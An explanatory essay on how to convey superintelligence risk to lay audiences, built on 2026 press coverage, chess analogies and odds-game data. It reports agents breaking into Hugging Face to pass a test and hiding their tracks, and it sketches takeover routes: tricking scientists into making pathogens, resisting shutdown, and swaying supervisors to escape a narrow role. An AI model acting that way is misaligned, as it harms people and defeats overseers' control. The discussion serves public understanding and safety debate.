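# Explaining to non-specialists how a superintelligent system could cause harm

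## Why people ask how it would happen, and what an answer must do

Some AI researchers believe that an AI system far more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. People who hear this for the first time tend to ask how a computer program would do it. There is no past case to cite, so anyone who answers has to decide how much detail to give. Researchers who share the worry have made quite different choices.

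The question reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that the people building it believe this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed, and gave a personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. In posts that Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes, he also wrote that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about far stronger systems, which AI might help to build by improving itself.

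Two days later, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). A friend on the arts beat of a local newsroom had messaged Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, to ask about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini complained that Coxon's post could not help the friend because it was vague and had no specific examples that the public or regulators could act on.

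Other journalists tried to explain how AI could kill people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) appeared the day after the resignation. In *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, published by Hindustan Times, Sam Schechner of the Wall Street Journal took up two questions that "many humans" were now asking: how it could happen, and why people who believe it could would build the AI anyway. CNN and the Associated Press ran explainers later in the month. *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？*, from MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that the magazine held an online event for subscribers, who sent in more questions than its staff could answer in 30 minutes.

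Coxon also tried to answer the question in a CNN interview. According to i24NEWS's *A senior AI researcher who resigned warns*, Coxon described autonomous agents breaching critical infrastructure and producing biological weapons, and added that current models are not intelligent enough to outwit people on that scale. Coxon later wrote, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," in a post that the Associated Press quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026).

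Many of the explainers mixed the danger of people using a powerful AI as a weapon with the danger of an AI escaping human control. Axios and Schechner both distinguished the two, but the examples readers got were often of the first. The Associated Press used a report from the research organisation RAND to describe nuclear war and engineered pathogens, and in RAND's bioweapon scenario people plan and carry out the attack. That danger is serious, but describing it does not explain how a superintelligent system could cause harm when no person wanted it to.

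### Superintelligent and misaligned

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, including planning, persuasion and research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects extinction if anyone builds such a system with present methods, uses a slightly stricter definition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) applies the term to AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. News outlets use the term more loosely. The Associated Press treated "superintelligent AI" and "artificial general intelligence" as two names for one thing, while Axios called general intelligence the forerunner of superintelligence. A listener who pictures only a somewhat better chatbot will reasonably find every later step of the explanation absurd.

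A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, however much or little damage those goals do. For example, a customer-service bot that cuts calls short because its training rewarded short calls is misaligned but nearly harmless. The Associated Press instead defined misalignment by conduct: acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. A misaligned system might do all of these things, but it might also do none of them for a long time, which is part of what worries researchers.

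Neither definition involves hatred, and the argument for danger does not depend on it. Almost every goal is easier to reach with more money, electricity, computers and raw material, and a system that is switched off cannot reach any goal. So a capable system with nearly any aim has a reason to gather resources, which people also use, and to keep people from interfering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known illustration is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which ends up turning the Earth into paper clip factories. In a small real case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in order to do well on a test, as Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review points out in Halk TV's *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if such systems do not care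 about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". That conclusion depends heavily on the "if", because the argument covers only what a powerful and indifferent system would have reason to do and does not establish that developers will build one.

### The two usual answers

In CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, collected the answers in circulation and offered a reason for calm with nearly every one.

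| Scenario | What happens | Walsh's reason for calm |
|---|---|---|
| We'll never know | A superintelligence uses a method that people cannot imagine | Superintelligence is perhaps still some distance away |
| Paper clips | A system with a badly specified goal turns all available matter, people included, into paper clips | Permits, courts and protesters would get in the way |
| Bioweapons | A superintelligence makes and releases a new pathogen | Viruses that spread easily are typically less deadly |
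| Nuclear war | AI gets into the chain of command, or gives the military false intelligence | Stockpiles are down, though still enough to kill perhaps half of humanity |
| Other humans | Lost jobs, misinformation and fake companionship break society apart | None |

Walsh orders the list from vague to precise and argues that this is also the order from least to most probable. The first four items do get more precise, but the fifth, in which society breaks and "slowly but surely" stops being able to support human life, is rather vague. It also doesn't require superintelligence. Still, the list is a fair sample of what a curious person heard that month, and nearly everything in it is a version of one of two answers.

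One answer is "we cannot know, because it is smarter than us". If people can foresee a certain method, a superintelligence could work out that they foresee it, and then conceal the plan or pick another. If they cannot foresee the method, they do not know what to watch for. Either way, a list of dangers drawn up beforehand gives poor protection. Soares made this argument to CNN, whose article Scripps News ran as *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. He said the system to fear is one that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons of its own, or with something more advanced, rather than one that seizes existing nuclear weapons.

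The short answer, that humans can't predict what a superintelligence would do, sounds like an evasion to a doubtful listener. Walsh calls it an "annoying catch-22" because only a superintelligence could say what a superintelligence would do, so asking a human is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that this kind of argument is "handwaving". Xing would accept it in casual conversation, and perhaps in a debate, but thinks that law and regulation need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that a claim nobody could disprove has the form of a religious argument. These complaints are fair when the short answer is given alone. It could defend any prediction about any sufficiently clever agent, and the listener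 has to take it on trust that the system would be that clever and would have the opportunity to cause harm.

The other answer is a specific story. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts of advanced AI, gave one to CNN. He said scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and a much smarter system could trick a scientist into building and releasing a deadly virus. A story like this gives people something to picture, and therefore something to dispute. Xing replied that making a pathogen is like assembling Lego without instructions, where the order of the pieces, the temperature and the surroundings all matter and one misplaced piece brings down the whole. Xing also pointed out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available online, but that laws and supply chain controls have kept the weapons rare.

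People naturally respond to any story of this kind with "We would just stop that", and they usually propose a remedy, such as screening laboratories, keeping weapons off the network, or not giving AI an army of robots. Some of these measures are worth having anyway, but they are weak replies to the general claim because each blocks only the route the story described. The speaker then describes another route, the listener proposes a way to block that one too, and the exchange has no natural end. The nuclear case shows how little such an exchange can settle, because the same example is used to support different conclusions. Khlaaf told CNN that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, and cited Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, because somebody had to carry it in on a USB drive. Walsh cites the worm's delivery by USB drive to show that an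 attack can succeed even on a system that is cut off from the internet.

After enough objections to a story, the people telling it tend to say that the details never mattered, since a superintelligence would find some other way. CNN reported that for Soares and others who share this view, the details are "beside the point". That position may be consistent, but this response does the most damage to trust, because a listener who has just spent ten minutes on the details sees a claim being changed to get around every objection. Saying at the start that the story is only an example helps, but thirty-second clips often leave that caveat out.

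Some critics reject such stories altogether. Will Douglas Heaven, a senior editor at MIT Technology Review, wrote in answers published by Halk TV that people can invent any number of terrible stories unconnected to what the technology can do or where it is going. A better story would not answer this objection, because Heaven doubts the premise as well as the plot. Heaven also fears that the stories distract from more urgent problems with present AI and the companies that make it.

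### What the listener may be doubting

"How would it kill us?" can therefore stand for several different doubts. A full explanation may have to carry four separate claims:

- The system is much more capable than people.
- Its goals conflict with ours.
- It can act in the world, and not only produce text.
- We could not stop it in time.

MIRI divides its own case along similar lines. It argues that AI capability has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely be goal-oriented, that it would very likely have the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. The last step combines two claims, that the system would have the power to act and that people would fail to stop it, and this is where most people ask how. Walsh's remark about permits and protesters and Xing's point about supply chains are objections to this step. Walsh's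 other remark, that superintelligence is perhaps still some distance away, is a doubt about capability, so a scenario involving a pathogen or a power grid will not answer it.

It helps to find out which claim is in dispute before telling a story. The methods and comparisons that follow mainly concern the last two claims, that the system could act in the world and that people would fail to stop it. They assume a very capable system with goals that conflict with ours, and an honest speaker will acknowledge that this is a large assumption.

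An answer must also name the outcome. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, complains that people use "existential risks" to mean very different things, but credits Hubinger with at least being clear that he meant "kill all humans". According to Axios, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Schechner adds enfeeblement, in which people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer understand or direct their own future. A pathway (a chain of steps, each with a stated mechanism, from an AI system's existence to large-scale harm) may convincingly explain how one of these outcomes could happen but be hopeless for another. Walsh's nuclear war, for example, would be a catastrophe, killing perhaps half of humanity, but it doesn't answer someone who asks how everyone could die.

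### Three tests of an explanation

The failures above suggest three ways to check whether a listener has understood an explanation. A listener can pass all three checks and still think the danger is remote.

An answer must let the listener restate the mechanism. Larsen's story is easy to repeat because each step explains the next. The scientist already takes advice from the system, the system gives advice whose purpose the scientist does not see, and the scientist makes the virus. By contrast, Axios' explainer includes the claim that a rogue AI could "centralize power in a way that would bring down civilization". A reader can repeat that phrase but cannot say what would happen first.

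An explanation must make clear which parts are illustration. People who use the example of the paper clip machine don't expect it to happen. They use it to show indifference, and a listener who takes it for a forecast will argue about factories. The same problem arises with testimony. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the extinction warnings, found Coxon's thread useful as evidence of what people inside the laboratories think. But Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also observed that some of what Coxon says is true and some speculative, that part of it is outside Coxon's expertise, and that the media too rarely mark the difference. An explainer can briefly say which parts have happened, which are guesses, and which are there to help the listener picture the harm.

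**Does the listener know what would count against it?** Khlaaf demands this, and it is harder to meet than the other requirements because nobody can wait for an extinction to check the prediction. The individual steps are easier to check. CNN's article illustrates this with Elon Musk's promise to put people on Mars in five to seven years, which can be tested by asking whether the company has a vehicle that would go there, or a lander. For a loss of control, according to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of its day could not bring about a loss of control. If new models stopped improving at those abilities, or if monitoring reliably caught every attempt to hide, the case for this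 pathway would weaken, and a speaker should be willing to say so beforehand. Evidence for the risk needs the same care. In the Hugging Face break-in, Schechner reports in the Hindustan Times, the agents took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. That is direct evidence about access and concealment, but almost none about whether an AI could get a virus made.

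## Explaining how a result can be predicted when the method cannot

Someone who cannot foresee what a capable agent will do can often foresee what it will achieve. People often leave this out and say only, "We cannot know, because it is smarter than us." In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagines visiting a distant city where a local friend drives him to the airport. He cannot predict whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight at each junction, but he is sure enough of arriving that he gets into the car with a flight to catch. He would be just as sure if the friend lived across town and took completely different turns.

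To predict that he will reach the airport, the passenger needs to know only that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there and knows the city reasonably well. He doesn't need to know the streets himself. Yudkowsky finds this odd because people usually think of prediction as working forward from the present one step at a time, and the passenger doesn't know the steps.

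### The argument step by step

Chess allows a more exact version, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning:

1. If you could predict every move of a better player, you could play as well as that player. You would ask yourself what they would do in your position, and do it.
2. You cannot play that well, so you cannot predict every move.
3. You do know what the player is trying to bring about, and that they are much better at it than you are.
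4. So you can be more confident about the result than about any of the moves.

The conclusion of step 2 is called Vinge's principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, but the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. *Vinge's Principle*, on Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking about AI, limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, presents that unpredictability as a formal impossibility result.

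Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure what result it will get. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the standard example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not work out its moves in their heads, or they could have played at that level themselves. But they knew its moves would tend towards a win, because they had written the rule it used to choose them. As such a program gets stronger, its makers can be more confident of the result but less confident of its next move.

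"Cannot predict" here means "cannot predict exactly". In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games of chess a year, points out that he could still make some decent guesses about Kasparov's moves. Kasparov will not make a move that lets Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next turn. He probably won't leave his queen where Yudkowsky can take it, but that guess is much less safe, since a great player may sacrifice a queen for a reason an amateur can't see. Similarly, someone might reasonably expect an AI to resist being switched off even if they have no idea how it would do so.

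A reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. That is true, though it would take an absurdly long time, and the page claims only that people cannot do it without a machine's help. Someone who runs a second copy of the program to find out its next move is relying on the program's chess ability rather than their own. Developers do something similar when they test a copy of an AI system before release, but they learn only how it behaves in the test.

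### An opponent who moves at random

You can expect to beat an opponent who draws each move out of a hat, even though you can't predict the moves. This example is the simplest answer to a listener who says that if you can't predict the moves, you know nothing about the game.

Yudkowsky's own version of the comparison answers the objection that it is unfair because the hat is more unpredictable than Kasparov. Suppose he estimates, for each position, how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. On every turn, his forecast of the computer's next move would be the same as his forecast for Kasparov, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

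Identical forecasts can go with opposite results because they capture how often each opponent makes a surprising move, but not whether the move is any good. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a startling queen sacrifice a 2% chance in each of a hundred positions, and his estimates are right on average. Kasparov will make the sacrifice about twice, in positions where it works. The computer will also make it about twice, but it picks the positions at random, so it will usually just lose its queen.

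For the same reason, Yudkowsky is pleased when the computer makes a move he thought very unlikely, but worried when Kasparov does, because Kasparov has probably seen something he hasn't. A strong player chooses the move they rate above all the others, so an odd choice suggests that the move is better than the observer thought. Professional Go players learned this from DeepMind's program AlphaGo. According to a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, they expected a strong player to build up a visible lead in territory early on, so when AlphaGo didn't, they thought it was making mistakes.

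Some readers of the 2008 posts pointed out that a predictable result does not require intelligence. A pinball bounces around unpredictably but still ends up in the hole at the bottom. A comment under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a fair coin: nobody can predict a single toss, but over many tosses it will land heads about half the time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar example in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Steven Adler's review, they call it an "easy call" that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, whatever path each molecule takes.

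These examples show that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its course, but nothing in them adjusts to an obstacle. If someone blocks the hole, the pinball stops somewhere else, and if someone puts the ice cube in the freezer, it doesn't melt. A driver who finds a road closed takes another road. Another reader brought up a thermostat, which is closer to the driver. Nobody can say when it will turn the heating on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but it will keep the room at 20°C by responding to changes in temperature. Whether a process can adjust to obstacles matters for the AI case, because people would presumably be trying to prevent the result.

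### Putting a number on the chess case

Chess players have a standard way to turn a difference in skill into a forecast. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings gives each player's expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(difference/400))

The rating difference is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0, so the expected score is a player's average score per game over many games. Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09, and each further 400 points divides that by roughly ten.

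In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal works out an extreme case. titotal has a rating of about 1100, while Stockfish 14, a chess program far stronger than any human, has an estimated rating of 3549. Dividing the difference of 2,449 by 400 gives about 6.12, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so titotal's expected score is about 1 in 1.3 million. Against Magnus Carlsen, whose rating titotal gives as 2853, it would be about 1 in 24,000.

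These figures look more precise than they are. titotal calls such estimates somewhat crude for very large differences in skill. Ratings come from games between players near enough in strength for the results to be informative, and nobody has played the millions of games needed to check the formula at a gap of 2,449 points. titotal's rating came from an online calculator that converts scores from a chess website, and an error of 100 points would change the answer by a factor of almost two. An expected score also counts a draw as half a win, so 1 in 1.3 million is not necessarily the chance of winning. A player who drew one game in 650,000 and lost the rest would have the same expected score.

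When the odds are that long, unlikely events unrelated to chess skill matter more than the ratings. titotal thinks that the real chance of beating Stockfish is much lower than the formula gives, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code, and that a game against Carlsen would depend mostly on whether he was drunk.

A speaker can safely say that the amateur would essentially never win, and should probably leave out the 1.3 million figure. The figure also assumes that both sides start with all their pieces, and titotal usually won when the engine played without its queen. A contest with humanity has no Elo rating, so the figure shouldn't be applied to one.

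The stronger player doesn't have to be perfect to win. In the discussion under *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, one participant describes chess problems a couple of hundred moves deep that people can solve and computers cannot, because people notice that every move is forced. Another sums up the point as "Dominant doesn't mean perfect". A listener who objects that AI systems make silly mistakes is right about the mistakes, but the objection holds only if people could exploit them often enough to win.

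### What the argument needs

The prediction works only when the observer knows or can infer the agent's aim, the gap in relevant skills is large, many strategies are possible, and the agent has enough opportunity to act. If any of these conditions is missing, a very capable agent may fail, or succeed at something the observer did not expect.

Suppose Kasparov plays a small child and wants to encourage them. He may well lose on purpose, and his skill would make the loss more convincing. An observer has to know that he is trying to win before predicting that he will. Saying that a player is trying to win does not require any view about the player's feelings. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the two describe Stockfish as "wanting" to win simply because it defends its pieces, lays traps and ends up winning.

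The comparison between chess and AI is weakest when it comes to the system's aim. Deep Blue's programmers knew its aim because they had written it. Developers of present systems use training to adjust billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from those numbers what the system will pursue. An observer therefore has to infer something about the aim from more general considerations. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. Someone who found superconducting cables in it could conclude that it was built to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. People reason similarly when they expect an AI with almost any goal to gather resources. The inference is sensible, but it leaves an observer knowing much less about the AI's aim than a chess player knows about an opponent's.

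The result is predictable only if the skill gap is large. A chess player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of only about 0.64, so a spectator who bets on that player to win a single game will often lose. The gap must also be in the relevant skills. Kasparov's superiority at chess would not help him in a swimming race. In a conflict with people, the relevant skills would include planning, persuasion and research, and a system that proves theorems better than any mathematician could still be bad at deceiving a security guard.

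Greater intelligence gives an advantage only when there are many possible strategies. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and even the cleverest player in the world can't do any better, because ordinary people already know the best moves. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if more thinking keeps turning up better options. Guessing a long random password isn't rich either. A genius has no advantage there, because a nearly correct guess brings nobody closer to the answer. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* says that someone far more intelligent than a meteorologist would still find it hard to give a better forecast for a date a year ahead. The commenter suspects that a struggle for world domination might be similar, because intelligence may help only on average over a long time.

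In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one participant answers the weather example by pointing out that chaotic systems are also easy to steer, since a tiny push can have a large effect later. This answer is only partly convincing, because steering such a system requires knowing its exact state, which forecasters don't.

As Arbital mentions, the noughts and crosses example also has a loophole, because a human opponent can be distracted or bribed. The game itself is trivial, but a clever player who can act outside the grid has plenty of options. The same loophole may exist in any plan to keep an AI in a narrow role, since the AI may have few good moves within the role but many more if it can influence the people who supervise it.

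The last condition is opportunity. If Kasparov takes over a game in which every legal move leads to checkmate, he loses. A friend who knows the roads well still can't drive you to the airport without petrol. Kraus makes the same point about AI, that intelligence is not the same as power, and lists ways to reduce a system's opportunities. Companies could guard the files that make up a model so that it cannot copy itself elsewhere, biology laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read an AI's messages and memory for signs of a plot. Billions of other capable AI agents might also exist by then, and some could help to stop the system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. General restrictions on opportunity can work even if nobody has guessed the system's plan, unlike measures that block one particular scenario.

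### The dog that cannot imagine nuclear war

Toby Walsh's comparison with the family dog is much weaker than this argument, though it sounds similar, because its only point is that we are ignorant. The dog cannot imagine a nuclear war, but it can't imagine a vaccine or central heating either, so it could not tell from its ignorance alone whether its owners were about to destroy it or cure it.

The observer in the chess argument has knowledge that the dog lacks. Yudkowsky does not understand Kasparov's moves, but he knows what Kasparov wants and roughly how good he is. Arbital's page explicitly rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own. The chess argument also answers Walsh's complaint about a catch-22, since a very weak player who cannot predict a champion's moves can still predict that the champion will beat an amateur.

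Comparisons with animals can still help explain why any list of methods will be incomplete. Conitzer, in *Ant-Aligned Humans*, notes that people cannot give direct examples of options no human could have dreamed of, so he asks instead how ants might have tried to make humans serve ants' interests. Chess is a poor illustration of unforeseen methods because both players know all the rules. Arbital's example is that someone in the 11th century who saw the blueprint of a modern air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a room.

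It is easy to overstate how unpredictable the method would be. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that in a well-understood field such as energy, even a superintelligence's solution would probably be something humans had at least considered. A speaker who says that we could not foresee the method should not suggest that it would look like magic.

### Is the prediction consistent, and can anyone test it?

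Some listeners will notice that the speaker first calls the future unknowable and then says how it ends. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is impossible in some respects but not all. The winner is easy to predict even though the moves are hard to predict, so there is no contradiction.

That answers the objection about methods, but a similar objection about goals is harder to answer. The website claims only that a smarter AI is more likely to reach "whatever destination" it was steering toward. In chess, everyone knows the destination, but the same two authors write in their book that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict". A critic can therefore ask how they know those preferences would be fatal to us.

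People who use the chess comparison can answer that almost any goal an AI might have involves resources that people need, so the details don't matter, much as one can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing the winning numbers. But this works only if training selects goals in something like the way a lottery draws numbers, which critics deny. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that training acts directly on the network that produces an AI's behaviour, so its goals should end up close to what the developers trained for. They compare this to a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest and predictably comes to condemn it too. The chess comparison cannot show which side is right about training.

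Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, also argue more generally that the theory cannot be tested. They say that a theory of how training shapes goals should make predictions about today's systems, and that one that only makes predictions about future superintelligences is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence. But millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in its training, and they rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that an AI trained to sound friendly will sound friendly whatever its goals are. Barnett and colleagues think the same reasoning could be used to accuse a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of plotting to poison everyone. Such a plot is possible, but nobody should believe in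 it without specific evidence.

A defender can reply that the general claim about results and methods is testable. Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a mere grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would make the same guesses about both. But he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he still predicts that Kasparov will probably win, and a run of defeats for Kasparov would show that he was wrong. This is a good reply, but as one of his readers noted, people are confident in Kasparov because of his track record. A superintelligence has no track record. The speaker defines it as highly skilled, but a definition can't show that its skill would be enough to defeat humanity.

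Another reply is that a claim can be hard to test and still be true. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts this even though its author expects developers to solve the problem gradually, and adds that much of anyone's estimate depends on prior beliefs and how much weight they give to theory over observation. A reader of the Mechanize essay goes further and argues that the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. That could be right, but if the theory predicts friendly behaviour now whether or not the system is dangerous, then friendly behaviour can never count as evidence of safety, which is what Barnett and colleagues complained about.

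On balance, their objection is a serious one against confident claims about what an AI will want, but much weaker against the narrower claim that a far more capable system would probably win if it had goals opposed to ours and the chance to act on them. A speaker can also partly answer the objection by saying in advance what would weaken the case, such as finding that greater capability no longer brought more success on messy, real-world tasks, or that systems kept to the goals their developers intended when they gained new powers.

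Forecasts of AI capability show how specific such statements can be. Ren gave an 85% probability that a leading AI system would score over 90% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the end of August 2026. Ren also gave a 60% probability that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November. Equally specific forecasts about goals would answer Barnett and colleagues better than another parable would.

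### A version in three sentences

A speaker with half a minute could use these three sentences, in this order:

| Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|
| "If you play chess against someone far better than you, you can't say which moves will beat you, but you can say who will win." | Separates the result from the method, using a case that most people already accept |
| "You couldn't predict someone who moved at random either, but you'd expect to beat them, so what matters is knowing what your opponent is trying to do and how good they are at it." | Shows that the prediction depends on knowledge of the opponent, and so is more than an appeal to mystery |
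| "If we built an AI far better than us at planning, persuasion and research, and it wanted something we would try to stop, we should expect it to win unless we had left it too little chance to act." | Applies the argument to AI and states the assumptions, so that the listener can dispute them |

A listener who then asks "But why would it want that?" has understood the argument and found the assumption that the chess analogy does not support. The speaker then has to explain why many different goals would lead an AI to compete with people for resources, which more chess examples will not do. The speaker should also admit that researchers disagree about whether training will produce such goals.

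## Using chess as the example, and what handicap games show

Suppose an amateur chess player has found an opening that wins every game at the local club, and believes it will beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player. A friend says Carlsen will win anyway. The amateur asks which move Carlsen will use against the opening, and immediately shows how to counter the one the friend suggests. The friend says Carlsen will then play something better. The amateur objects that the friend conveniently can't say what the better move is. The friend admits this and explains that neither of them is good enough to find it, which is also why the amateur will lose.

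People who explain AI risk tell versions of this story to listeners who keep asking how a superintelligence would get past a particular safeguard. The amateur can refute the friend's suggestions, but that shows only that the amateur can out-argue the friend. The most useful lesson is that someone who can answer every attack they think of may still have missed one that a far more capable attacker could find. So "I can't see how it would get out" is weak evidence that it couldn't. The story doesn't show that every plan fails, though, since the amateur could avoid losing by refusing to play Carlsen.

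The story also assumes that both players start with sixteen pieces. In a conflict with an AI, people would start with the armies, the power stations and the courts, and some sceptics reply that humanity is the one in Carlsen's position. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity's position to an amateur's against a grandmaster, and argued that there is little point in discussing the details of such a fight. titotal answers that an amateur with an extra queen can beat a grandmaster, or even Stockfish. Chess players can test claims like this with odds games, a long-established format in which the stronger side starts with one or more pieces missing.

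### An amateur with an extra queen

In 2023 titotal, a player rated about 1100, used the board editor on the free chess site Lichess to remove pieces from Stockfish's side and set the engine to its highest level. Stockfish won only one game in ten without its queen and about half without its two bishops. Without a rook, it won nearly all of them. titotal lost about 20 games in a row before getting a draw and needed some 30 more to get a win, a win rate of about 2%.

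At queen odds, titotal tried to avoid bad mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, titotal started with 39 points against 30, a lead of 30%. Once all the knights and bishops had been traded, the count was 27 against 18, a lead of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, so the results at rook odds look surprisingly bad. titotal explains that a rook sits in the corner for the first part of the game, when Stockfish is in effect playing with equal forces. By the time the extra rook could come into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. An advantage that people can't use early may be worth much less than its nominal value.

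People also need some skill to use an advantage. As a child, titotal often lost to a much stronger father who played without a queen. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, quoted in the post, estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a player of about international master level (the title below grandmaster), but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon give a piece away anyway.

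titotal concludes that there will always be some gap in resources that intelligence cannot overcome. This is obviously true at the extreme, since nobody can checkmate with a bare king. titotal's more interesting point is that the Carlsen argument cannot tell anyone where the limit lies. Someone could have argued, just as confidently, that Stockfish is so much better than an amateur that it would find a way to win without its queen, and they would have been wrong. But titotal also accepts that the experiment says very little about what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict with an AI.

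### Engines trained to give odds

Nobody designed Stockfish for odds games, and some readers objected in 2023 that a purpose-built engine would do much better. Stockfish looks for the move that holds up best against perfect replies. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against perfect replies, so it may choose one that only delays defeat, such as a trade that makes the amateur's task easier. A human master giving odds to a pupil would set traps instead. Joshi (2025) reports in *Search-contempt* that even the top engines before 2023 could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds.

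Volunteers adapted Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, to play handicap games. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent will reply less well. This was not enough when the engine started without several pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) describes a network that seemed to "hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board and so neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence had left. The volunteers then trained networks on handicap games, and the results improved sharply.

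| When | Leela started without | Human side | Time limit | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, before special training | A knight | David Navara | Rapid and blitz | Lost 3–7 |
| After special training | A knight | Awonder Liang | Rapid and blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | A knight | Joel Benjamin | Classical | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
| By mid-2025 | A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
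| Mid-2025 | A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | A rook | Players averaging 2166 | Classical | Won 22–9 |

The four named players are grandmasters. In blitz each side has a few minutes for the whole game, in rapid perhaps 15, and in classical chess an hour or more. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports the first three matches, and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) gives Nakamura's scores. Nakamura expected the missing rook to matter more than it did.

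The last match in the table is the most informative about slow chess. On 29 November 2025, strong players at a club in Jerusalem played online against the Leela bots, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. LeelaRookOdds, the version that starts without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, a normal player would need a rating of about 2321 to score as well against the same opponents. Against the titled players in the field, LeelaRookOdds won 9 games, drew 5 and lost 3. The engine ran on a home computer, moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once.

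LeelaRookOdds has done even better in fast games. Between February and December 2025 it played 59 games, most of them blitz, against identified grandmasters from the world's top 50. It won 39, drew 11 and lost 9.

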